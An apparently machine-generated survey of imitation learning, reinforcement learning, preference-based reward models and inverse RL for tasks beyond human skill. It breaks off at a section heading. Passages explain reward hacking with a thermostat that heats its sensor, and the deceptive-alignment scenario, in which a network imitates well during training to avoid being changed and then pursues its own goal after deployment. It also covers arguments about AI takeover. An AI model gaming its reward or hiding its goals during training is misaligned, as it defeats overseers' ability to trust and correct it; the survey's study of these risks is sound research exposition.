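# Reward-free alignment objectives and the limits of imitation and reinforcement learning for superhuman tasks

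## What rewards and demonstrations supply, and when people cannot supply them

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning (RL) are the two main ways of training a computer system to act. In imitation learning, the system copies the recorded actions of an expert, so it needs someone who can demonstrate the task. In RL, the system tries its own actions and shifts towards those that receive high scores, so it needs a score that reflects how well the task was done.

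Developers usually fine-tune large language models on example answers, then train them by reinforcement learning on scores that come from human preferences or from automatic checks, such as test suites for code. People can supply the examples and scores for ordinary requests, but they may be unable to for superhuman tasks, which no available person can perform at the level wanted. Nobody can demonstrate such a task, and whether anybody can score it varies from one task to the next. Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as their users intend, has to deal with the lack of both demonstrations and reliable scores, because a system trained on a poor substitute may become very good at something its users did not intend.

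### States, actions and policies

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains basic reinforcement learning terms using a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, such as "on whenever the room is below 70°F". The thermostat receives a reward of +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. It cannot change the physics that determines how fast the room warms.

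A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and its horizon $T$ is the number of steps it contains. Let $\tau$ be the sequence of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ in a rollout, and $p_\pi(\tau)$ its probability under a policy $\pi$. This probability is the chance of the first state multiplied, for every step, by the chance $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ that the policy picks the action taken and the chance that this action leads to the state that came next. Training changes only $\pi$, but changing $\pi$ also changes which states the agent meets later, and this causes much of the trouble with imitation.

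For a chatbot, the state is the user's prompt, the action is the entire answer, and the horizon is one step. An agent that books flights on a website has a longer horizon because each click affects the next page. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats the single answer as a special case of the multi-step problem. It adds that agents on the web or in conversation usually see only part of the true state. The flight-booking agent, for example, sees the page but not the airline's database.

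### Learning from an expert's actions

A demonstration is a record of the actions an expert took in the situations the expert met. Given $N$ such pairs of state and action, imitation learning in its simplest form, behavioural cloning, minimises the loss that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, write as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IL}}(\theta)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i).$$

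Here $\theta$ denotes the network's adjustable parameters. A step adds about 0.11 to the loss if the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gives 0.1, so training pushes probability towards whatever the expert did. Imitation is fast and stable because each recorded step comes with its own target and the learner never has to wait for an outcome. But the loss has no term for success, so training pushes the policy to copy the expert's mistakes as much as the expert's best moves.

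Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define the goal of imitation learning as approximating the expert's policy, and note that the learner is not generally designed to outperform the expert. Imitation can still be useful when the expert is a slow algorithm, because a compact network trained to imitate it can run faster and handle larger instances of the same problem.

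### Learning from a score

RL looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over rollouts and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Language-model training usually takes $\gamma=1$ and gives one score to the whole answer.

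The usual algorithms estimate a direction of improvement, which for a prompt $q$ and an answer $a$ is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}(q,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid q)\big].$$

The advantage $\hat{A}$ measures how far the answer's reward lies above or below a baseline, such as the average over several attempts at the same prompt. Imitation learning adjusts the same log-probabilities, but its actions come from the expert and all carry equal weight, whereas in RL the actions come from the learner and the reward sets the weights. A demonstration can therefore give the learner an action it might never have produced itself, while a reward only scores something the learner has already tried. This is why RL can surpass every human expert, but also why it stalls when no attempt succeeds.

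A language model begins RL with a great deal of ability already in place, and developers do not want to lose it. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model as it stood before this stage of training:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

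The prompt is $x$ and the answer is $y$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over the new policy's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to every answer and positive otherwise. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its base. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the model to the kinds of answer on which a learned reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

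This problem has an exact solution. With the definition of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ written out, both terms are averages over the policy's own answers, and dividing by $-\beta$ leaves the task of minimising the average of $\log[\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]-r/\beta$. Up to a constant, that average is itself a KL divergence, between $\pi$ and a reweighted copy of the base model. It reaches its minimum of zero only when the two are equal, so the best policy is

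$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

with $Z(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose correct answers get a reward of 1, all others get 0, and $\beta=0.2$. The exponential in the formula then multiplies the weight of a correct answer by about 148. If the base model answers correctly 1% of the time, the optimal policy does so about 60% of the time. If the base model is correct only one time in a million, the optimal policy is correct about one time in 6,700. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 would in theory raise that rate above 99%. In practice, training has to sample a correct answer before it can reward it, and a small $\beta$ amplifies errors in the reward as strongly as it amplifies correct rewards.

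### Rewards from comparisons

For many tasks nobody can write the reward down as a formula. People can, however, look at two answers and say which is better, and Rafailov and colleagues observe that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The standard way of turning them into a score is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that every answer has a hidden quality $r$ and that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

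$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two gives it 88%. Developers train a network, the reward model, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$ for each chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$. RL then uses the network's output as its reward.

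Only differences in score matter here, since adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Comparisons rank answers but provide no zero point above which an answer is good enough. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in the data is often merely the better of those on offer, and that every candidate may be wrong. This does little harm on easy questions, but when a question is beyond the judges' competence, their preference may record which wrong answer reads better.

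### Performing a task and judging the result

Comparisons help because performing a task and judging the result are separate abilities. Either can exist without the other, which gives four cases.

| Can people perform it? | Can they judge the result? | Example | Signal that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Booking a flight on a given date | Demonstrations and rewards |
| No | Yes | Finding a round trip through a huge road network that visits every junction exactly once | Rewards |
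| Yes | No | Writing computer programs that are sure to finish, when the judge must rule on any program at all | Demonstrations |
| No | No | Adding a new gene to a wild ecosystem without doing harm decades later | Neither, without further help |

Researchers have been most hopeful about tasks that people can judge but not perform. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), an early and influential formulation of the alignment problem, builds on this case. It proposes learning a reward from a user's feedback and using RL to learn how to earn it. The plan assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If so, users can train agents to do things the users could not do themselves. One of the paper's examples is the round trip in the table, where finding a route with known methods can take exponential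 time in the worst case, but checking a proposed route takes a moment. The other is AlphaGo, the Go program whose famous Move 37 no human would have recommended. Human opinion of that move would have been a poor reward, but the rules of Go still determined who won.

Leike and colleagues acknowledged that evaluating an answer is no easier than producing it when the whole output is a yes or a no, because the judge has nothing to inspect and must work out the question afresh. They argued that also asking for an explanation makes evaluation easier again, because explanations are easier to check than to produce. That seems right for a mathematical proof, but elsewhere it depends on whether the judge can tell a sound explanation from one that is only fluent.

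The program example differs from the others. A beginner can write a program that obviously finishes, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will finish. A judge could reject any work that is too complicated to check, but would then reject some good work. The difficulty is therefore greatest when the judge must rule on everything submitted, including work that an agent has designed to pass.

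Tasks that people can neither perform nor judge unaided are not especially unusual. Leike and colleagues note that material may be hard to evaluate because it is very technical, like machine code, very complex, like a company's computer network, or slow to show its effects, as with the introduction of a new gene. Yang and colleagues note that evaluators may need a model's help once tasks approach expert difficulty, which is still some way short of superhuman. In mathematics and programming, an automatic verifier, such as a proof checker or a test suite, can judge outputs in place of a person, so even a task far beyond human skill may have an excellent reward. Creative writing, open-ended questions and long interactions with other people or systems mostly lack such a verifier.

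### How each signal fails

Rewards fail when they are rare, wrong or absent. Suppose the thermostat earned its point only after a full week inside the two-degree band. The score would be accurate, but a thermostat that started out flipping its switch at random would almost never earn it. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that an agent moving at random can take exponential time to reach a reward in a far corner of its environment. More attempts, or better chosen ones, can help when a reward is rare.

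They do not fix an incorrect reward. If the score depends on the sensor and not on the room, the agent can earn full marks by heating the sensor, and more training only makes it better at doing so. Earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose is called reward hacking, and it can quickly come to dominate the agent's behavior. Under the formula for the optimal policy, overrating an answer by one point multiplies its relative probability by $\exp(1/\beta)$, which is again 148 when $\beta=0.2$.

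Without a reward, RL has nothing to maximise. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a web form that appears to go through, though the site doesn't show whether each field was correct. A developer who counted the confirmation page as success could reward the agent for submitting incorrect entries.

Demonstrations may fall short of the performance wanted. Leike and colleagues argued that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. They allowed that an imitator may outperform people by carrying out human action sequences faster and more consistently, but doubted that imitation would stay competitive in the longer term, except as a stepping stone towards research assistants that could help with alignment. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis also warn that suboptimal experts pass on their errors, though they review methods that correct for this.

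The other defect is incomplete coverage. Expert records of flight bookings show bookings that worked, so they may not include the page that appears after someone types an impossible date. A learner that makes this mistake reaches a state it has no example of, and one error can lead to the next. Dense demonstrations would remove the gap because they include expert actions for most of the situations the learner will reach, including those caused by its own mistakes. Coverage and level are independent. A grandmaster's games are very skilled but contain few of the positions that a beginner blunders into, while ten thousand hours of average driving contain nearly every situation on the road but no exceptional driving.

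### Four meanings of "reward-free"

Methods that try to do without a reward often carry the label "reward-free", and researchers attach it to four different things. In work on language models it frequently refers to preference training without a separate reward model. The leading method is the direct preference optimisation (DPO) of Rafailov and colleagues, which runs the formula for the optimal policy backwards. Solved for the reward, the formula reads

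$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the policy can learn directly from the comparisons. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to conflicting goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, with a set of preference pairs for each. Here "reward-free" means that the method has no explicit reward model. Every pair still records a judgement that one answer is better than another, and Lambert stresses that DPO is still fundamentally learning a reward model. Removing the separate reward model does not help when people cannot judge the answers.

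From here on, unless otherwise noted, "reward-free" has the stricter meaning that training uses no score from the environment or from people. This excludes DPO and related methods.

Jin and colleagues use "reward-free" to describe exploration that happens before anyone has specified a reward. The agent first explores the environment and records what happens. It later receives a reward function and must compute a good policy from the records alone. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a tolerated shortfall $\epsilon$, their method needs on the order of $S^2A/\epsilon^2$ rollouts, times a power of the horizon, and the same records can be used for any number of reward functions. An agent that knows its reward from the start needs fewer rollouts by a factor of about $S$, so in an environment with a thousand states, exploring without a reward takes roughly a thousand times as many. *Uncertainty-Aware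 Reward-Free Exploration with General Function Approximation* (2024) keeps the same two phases. This approach suits designers who expect to revise their reward many times, but they must still supply a reward before the agent can compute a policy.

Zhang and colleagues use "reward-free" to mean that the environment need not return a verifiable score. Expert demonstrations are reward-free in this sense, and so are the pages and error messages that result from an agent's own actions, which the researchers also use for training.

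The last use is in machines that assist people. The classical approach infers a person's reward from behaviour and then maximises it, which works badly if people act against their own goals, do not know them, or change them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) instead proposes training the assistant to increase the person's empowerment, which is how strongly the person's actions determine what happens later. The assistant still uses RL to maximise a number, but that number includes no estimate of what the person wants.

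## How far imitation can go beyond the people imitated

Better data can largely stop an imitator from drifting into situations its demonstrations never covered. Surpassing the expert is harder and usually takes many experts who differ from one another.

### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of an imitator's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$ over $T$ steps, and let $\pi_E$ be the expert's policy. Suppose that in the states the expert visits at step $t$, the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability $\epsilon_t$, and that these probabilities average $\epsilon$ over the $T$ steps.

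Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a state the expert might visit. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$. After that, the learner may be somewhere that appears nowhere in its training data. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 on that step and on every later one, which makes $T-t+1$ steps. Adding up these losses gives

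$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_E)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\ \le\ T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\ =\ T^2\epsilon.$$

For $\epsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$, the extra cost can reach 10, a tenth of the highest possible total. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the extra cost would be $T\epsilon=0.1$.

The worst case can occur. Suppose a learner gets the first step wrong in 10% of rollouts but otherwise always agrees with the expert in states the expert visits. Averaged over 100 steps, its error rate is 0.001. If a wrong first step spoils the whole rollout, a tenth of the rollouts have 100 spoiled steps, for an average of 10 per rollout. The same error rate spread evenly over the task would spoil about half as many steps, because later mistakes have fewer steps after them.

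*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports the problem in two video games. In one, the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human expert steered round a track that floats in space, and a linear controller learned to steer from shrunken images of the screen. Extra laps by the expert did not reduce the number of times the learner fell off, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained hardly any examples of recovering from a bad position.

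In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a near-optimal planning program. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the learner had no examples of what to do when standing right against one and often got stuck there. More demonstrations of expert play did not help.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

Ross and his co-authors' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It collects expert advice in the states that the learner actually reaches:

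1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything collected so far, and go back to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the developer keeps the policy that did best in validation. In early rounds, the expert can also take control part of the time, so that a weak policy does not fill the data with states a better one would never reach.

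The bound improves because $\epsilon$ now measures the learner's error rate in its own states. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Now imagine handing the task from the expert to the learner one step at a time. Each additional step in the learner's hands adds at most $u$ times its chance of disagreeing with the expert on that step, so over the whole task

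$$J(\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi_E)+uT\epsilon.$$

If the expert can recover from any mistake in three steps, the extra cost in the earlier example is at most 0.3. If mistakes can't be repaired, as when a car goes over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is $T^2\epsilon$ again. DAgger's guarantee has the same form with a constant added, and it holds after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$.

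In the racing game, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track after 15 training rounds of about one lap each. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes old and new policies at random, produced a policy that still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. In the Mario game, DAgger's learner travelled about 3,000 units on stages averaging a little over 4,200, and it learned to free itself from obstacles.

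The gain was smaller when Ross and colleagues tested handwriting recognition. A classifier that read each letter separately got 82% of letters right. Letting it use the previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. A wrong guess at one letter affects only a small part of the input for the next, so errors build up less.

DAgger depends on an expert who can still say what to do when the learner reaches an unfamiliar state. A driver can say which way to steer a skidding kart, but a mathematician shown half of a machine-written proof that uses a new construction may not know what the next line should be. On a superhuman task, the learner may well reach such states because it is doing something its experts never would, and their advice may then be wrong or unavailable. Even when the advice is good, DAgger trains the learner to match it, which doesn't help the learner surpass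 the expert.

### When demonstrations alone are enough

For years, results like these suggested that an imitator needed an expert it could query during training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the gap between imitators with and without such an expert is smaller than it looked. With the usual logarithmic loss, the number of demonstrations that behavioural cloning needs does not have to grow with the length of the task.

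The simplest case shows why. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the learner chooses among $N$ policies, one of which is the expert's own. The learner keeps a policy that reproduces all $n$ demonstrations from start to finish. A policy that would depart from the expert somewhere in more than a fraction $p$ of rollouts has a chance of at most $(1-p)^n\le e^{-pn}$ of passing this test. At most $N$ policies could slip through, so the chance that any of them does is at most $Ne^{-pn}$. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $p$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

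$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_E)\ \le\ R\,\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the most that a whole rollout can lose. With a million policies, a thousand demonstrations and $\delta=0.01$, the learner departs from the expert in at most 1.8% of rollouts, whether a rollout has a hundred steps or ten thousand. The older proof adds up a separate chance of error for every step, which is where one of its factors of $T$ comes from. Here a whole demonstration counts as one example.

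The result requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy and that the total at stake, $R$, does not grow with the task. If up to 1 can be lost at every step, the extra loss still grows only in proportion to $T$, rather than $T^2$. The set of candidate policies also must not become much richer as the task gets longer, which rules out learning a separate rule for every step. If the expert acts at random, the learner needs more demonstrations to reach the same accuracy.

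The video-game learners did not meet the condition that the learner be able to represent the expert's policy. A linear controller working from a tiny image could hardly reproduce a human driver's steering, and the Mario expert could simulate the game's internal state while its imitator saw only a grid of squares around the character. Such mismatches are common in practice, as when a robot's body differs from its demonstrator's or a small network copies a large one.

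*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners that may be unable to "walk on a tightrope" as well as the expert. If there is a bridge nearby, such a learner should take it, but an expert who always used the rope will not have demonstrated crossing the bridge. The paper examines methods that infer a reward from the demonstrations and then let the learner improve by local trial and error. It proves that these methods can avoid compounding errors if the learner's set of policies meets a certain condition, so some interaction with the environment can make up for demonstrations that the learner cannot follow.

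### Why plain imitation stops at the best expert

Now suppose that drift is no longer a problem and the learner copies its data perfectly. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked when such a learner could still outperform everyone who produced the data. They describe each of $k$ experts as a function $f_i$ that gives a probability $f_i(y\mid x)$ to every output $y$ for an input $x$. A reward $r(x,y)$ scores the outputs, and $R(f)$ is the average reward of $f$ over the test inputs. The learned model $\hat f$ achieves *transcendence* if

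$$R(\hat f)\ >\ \max_{i} R(f_i).$$

An imitator goes beyond the experts only if it outperforms the best single expert. Training never uses the reward, which serves only to measure the result.

In their basic setting, a randomly chosen expert labels each example. With unlimited data, the model that minimises the log loss is simply the average of the experts:

$$\hat f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}f_i(y\mid x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad R(\hat f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i).$$

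When sampled, a model that perfectly imitates a group of experts gives the answer of a randomly chosen expert each time. Its accuracy is therefore the group's average, which cannot exceed the accuracy of the best expert. If three experts answer 60%, 70% and 80% of questions correctly, the model answers 70% correctly, and more data or a larger network would not change this.

An imitating model can sometimes outperform the best expert it learned from, a result called transcendence, if it generates its answers differently. Language models have a setting called temperature, $\tau$, which raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. If three moves have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 66%, 24% and 11%, and a temperature near zero picks the leading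 move almost every time. Zhang, Zhu and their co-authors proved that low-temperature sampling achieves transcendence exactly when the experts' most popular answers earn a higher average reward than the best expert does. Lowering the temperature stops the model from reproducing the disagreements in its data but adds no new knowledge.

### Averaging away errors

This kind of improvement is called denoising. Suppose three experts each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right on 34.3% of questions, and exactly two are right on another 44.1%, so the majority is right on 78.4%. If all three fail on the same questions, the majority is right on 70%, the same as a single expert.

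A model may surpass an expert by imitating that expert alone. If the expert usually finds the best move but sometimes picks at random, the best move is still the most frequent one in their record, and a model trained on that record will play it when sampled at a low temperature.

Voting can also lower accuracy. If three independent experts are each right only 40% of the time, their majority vote is right 35.2% of the time. If 60% of the sources share a misconception, a model sampled at a temperature of 1 may still give the correct answer up to 40% of the time, but at a temperature near zero it never will. This matters a great deal for tasks at the edge of human ability, where the popular answer is more likely to be wrong.

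Zhang, Zhu and their co-authors tested denoising with chess. They trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, taken from a database of about a billion games on the website Lichess. The models learned to predict the next move from the text of the game, without access to a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers rated each model by its results over 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish. A model lost the game if it could not produce a legal move in five attempts.

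At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. They outperformed the players in their data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicted. The model capped at 1500 did not outperform the players in its data at any temperature.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Across 100 games by the model capped at 1000, the low temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from about 23% to 30%. Weak players often play reasonable moves until they make one serious blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so the most popular move tends not to be a blunder.

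The researchers suggest that the 1500 model's training games had too little variety. They argue that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes such errors. Moves in the stronger players' games did vary less, which is consistent with this explanation, but the researchers measured only positions that occurred more than 100 times, mostly in openings and endgames. Three rating caps are also few data points for a general rule. Still, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 ended up at about the same level, which would be expected if both had removed the players' individual mistakes and kept the ones they shared.

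Zhang, Zhu and colleagues write that denoising gives no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise.

### Drawing on the right specialist

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two further ways for a model to surpass the people it imitates. One is selection. People know about different things and tend to write about what they know, so the model learns each subject mainly from those who understand it.

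Suppose a doctor and a lawyer each answer 90% of questions in their own field correctly and 10% in the other's. On a test split evenly between medicine and law, each scores 50%. If each of them writes 90% of the training text in their own field, a faithful imitator gives the specialist's answer nine times out of ten and scores $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=82\%$, even at a temperature of 1. If both write equally about both fields, the imitator scores 50%, the same as each of them.

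The general condition for two experts $a$ and $b$ uses $g(a\mid x)$, the probability that $a$ wrote a training example about $x$, and $r_x(f_a)$, the average reward of $a$'s answers to it. The model can outperform both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\big(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b)\big)\big(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x)\big)\Big]>0.$$

Whoever is better at a question must tend to be the one who writes about it. The researchers do not give the model labels for who is good at what. Weighting or ranking the demonstrators would require that information, which the next section discusses.

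The researchers tested these ideas by building a large network of facts about invented people, countries and other entities, so that a model could not already have learned the answers. Each simulated expert held a mixture of true and false beliefs about these entities and wrote simple sentences stating them. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on this text and asked it to complete the facts.

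In the first test of denoising, every expert had a random set of errors. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The correct answer can be the most common one without a majority, because about 20 experts agree on it while the other 80 give many different wrong answers. Real misconceptions are rarely scattered this widely.

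To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas of expertise and let each expert know either 1% or 10% of the whole. With enough experts, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy, and it did better the more the experts kept to areas they knew. The experiment was fairly generous to the model, because people on the internet often write more freely about things they don't know than these experts did. Even in the least favourable setting, an expert who knew nothing about an area wrote down its facts only a fifth as often as one who knew it completely.

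### Combining what no one person knows

The other addition is generalisation, in which the model answers questions that none of its sources could. If one expert knows only that Ana was born in Freedonia and another knows only that Freedonia's capital is Glenport, neither can name the capital of Ana's birth country, but a model that learned both facts might.

Abreu and colleagues tested this with a larger model, the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They trained it on single facts from specialists in different areas and on 80,000 two-step questions that one specialist could answer alone. The test questions needed one fact from each of two specialists. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for guessing from how often entities and relations appear together. It had learned the individual facts almost perfectly, so most of its errors came from failing to combine them. Rewording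 the training paragraphs in varied ways raised the score to 37%.

Accuracy rose to over 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step, naming Freedonia before looking for its capital. The researchers point out that this turns generalisation into selection, because each step is now a question that some expert could have answered. This is also a reason to expect more from models that reason at length than from models that must answer at once, because a long argument can combine many facts that no one person has ever known all of, provided each step is familiar to someone.

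Together, these mechanisms explain how a chatbot trained on human text can know more than anyone who wrote it, and perhaps solve some problems that no individual has solved. But they all work only if the parts of the solution are in the data. The researchers say that their framework does not capture skill discovery, where a model acquires an ability that none of its sources has. Denoising could not teach the chess models a manoeuvre that every player in their data overlooked, because a move that nobody plays cannot become the most popular one. AlphaGo, which played Move 37, could learn from who won as well as by imitation.

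So imitation can surpass the best demonstrator, but how far depends on the demonstrators. They need to make different mistakes, write mostly about what they understand, or know facts that can be combined. If all the experts share a blind spot on a research problem, none of these advantages applies.

### What is lost by leaving imitation

A developer who wants more than this can turn to methods that reward results, but may lose a reason to expect the system to be safe. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that no one has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who had it would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be imitating people very badly. A more advanced imitator should imitate people better, so progress in imitation should make this outcome less likely.

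They contrast this with RL agents that plan over long periods. Training makes those agents as competent as possible, whether or not they behave as a person would. If taking control of resources would help such an agent earn its reward, the objective itself does not penalize this.

The main objection is that a system can look like an imitator in training without being one. In the deceptive alignment scenario, which Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019, a neural network develops an internal process with its own goal. This process recognises that it is in training and imitates people well so that training does not change it. Once developers deploy the system, the process stops imitating people and pursues its goal, so good imitation during training would not be evidence of safety afterwards.

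Cohen and Hutter give two replies. First, the scheming process would need beliefs that training does little to encourage. It stays in the network only because it helps predict human actions, and it can do that without modeling itself as part of a lasting world that its outputs can affect. Second, the network must contain a part that works out what a human would do, and throughout training the scheming process does nothing useful except pass on that part's answer. A fixed connection would do this just as well, so training updates that improve prediction should gradually remove the process or put its parameters to better use.

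Cohen and Hutter say that their second reply is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. It is harder to defend if, for instance, the scheming process and the human simulation share parameters. Their replies make deceptive alignment in imitators seem less likely, but they are arguments about what training should do, and the paper includes no experiment to test them.

The argument also concerns only threats to human survival, and an accurate imitator could still lie, steal and sabotage, as people do. It also depends on the imitation staying accurate, but the work on compounding errors shows that a learner may behave unlike any human once it reaches states outside its data. Finally, the methods that lift an imitator above its sources make it less like any one of them. A model that combines the skills of thousands of specialists and removes their individual mistakes is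 not a good imitation of a person, so humanity's record of no one ever taking over the world is weaker evidence about what the model would do.

Even so, the model's behaviour is still based on that of the people in the data. RL can move it as far from theirs as the reward favours, because it makes high-scoring actions more likely even if hardly anyone would have chosen them. The KL penalty limits this, but a developer who wants abilities that the base model almost never shows has to weaken the penalty, which also weakens the main reason to expect humanlike behaviour.

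## Inferring a reward from imperfect demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (inverse RL) infers people's aims from their behaviour, then trains a policy to achieve those aims rather than copy the behaviour. If people know what they want but perform badly, a machine trained this way could outperform all of them without anyone writing down a reward. However, the same behaviour can fit many aims, which may differ most in situations no person has reached.

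### From behaviour to a reward

In its classical form the method has four steps:

1. Assume that the demonstrator was trying to maximise some total reward.
2. Describe each state $s$ by a list of features $\phi(s)$, such as a car's distance from the kerb, and write the unknown reward as a weighted sum, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$.
3. Find weights $w$ under which the demonstrator scores at least as well as the alternatives. If $\Phi_E$ and $\Phi_\pi$ are the average feature totals of the demonstrator and of another policy $\pi$, this means $w\cdot(\Phi_E-\Phi_\pi)\ge 0$ for every $\pi$.
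4. Use RL to train a policy on the fitted reward.

Suppose a driver with unsteady hands tries to park close to the kerb without touching it. If the fitted reward favours closeness and penalises contact, a steadier machine will park better than the driver. But if the driver misjudges distances and always stops 40 cm out, step 3 looks for a reward that makes this the best place to stop, so the machine may learn to park precisely 40 cm out. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) say most inverse RL fails to outperform its demonstrators because it looks for a reward that justifies everything they did, including their mistakes.

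One common method trains a policy whose average feature totals equal those of the demonstrations. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the policy then earns the same average reward as the demonstrators, whatever the true weights are. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, object that poor demonstrations then offset good ones.

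Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, worked out when a policy trained on a fitted reward is sure to outperform its demonstrators. Let $V$ be the true expected reward, discounted by $\gamma$, and $V_D$ the demonstrators' average. Let $e$ be the largest error of the fitted reward in any state, and $d$ the largest gap in any feature total between the trained policy and the truly best policy $\pi^*$. If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most one, the trained policy outperforms the demonstrators whenever

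$$V(\pi^*)-V_D\ >\ d+\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $e=0.01$, the last term is 2, on a scale where earning 1 at every step would total 100. Demonstrators who fall 3 points short of the best policy are beatable if $d$ is below 1, but there is no guarantee against demonstrators who fall only 1 point short. Weaker demonstrators are easier to beat, which should help on superhuman tasks, where everyone is far from the best possible performance. But $e$ covers every state, including those no demonstrator has visited, and nothing in the demonstrations keeps it small there.

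### Two rewards that fit the same demonstrations

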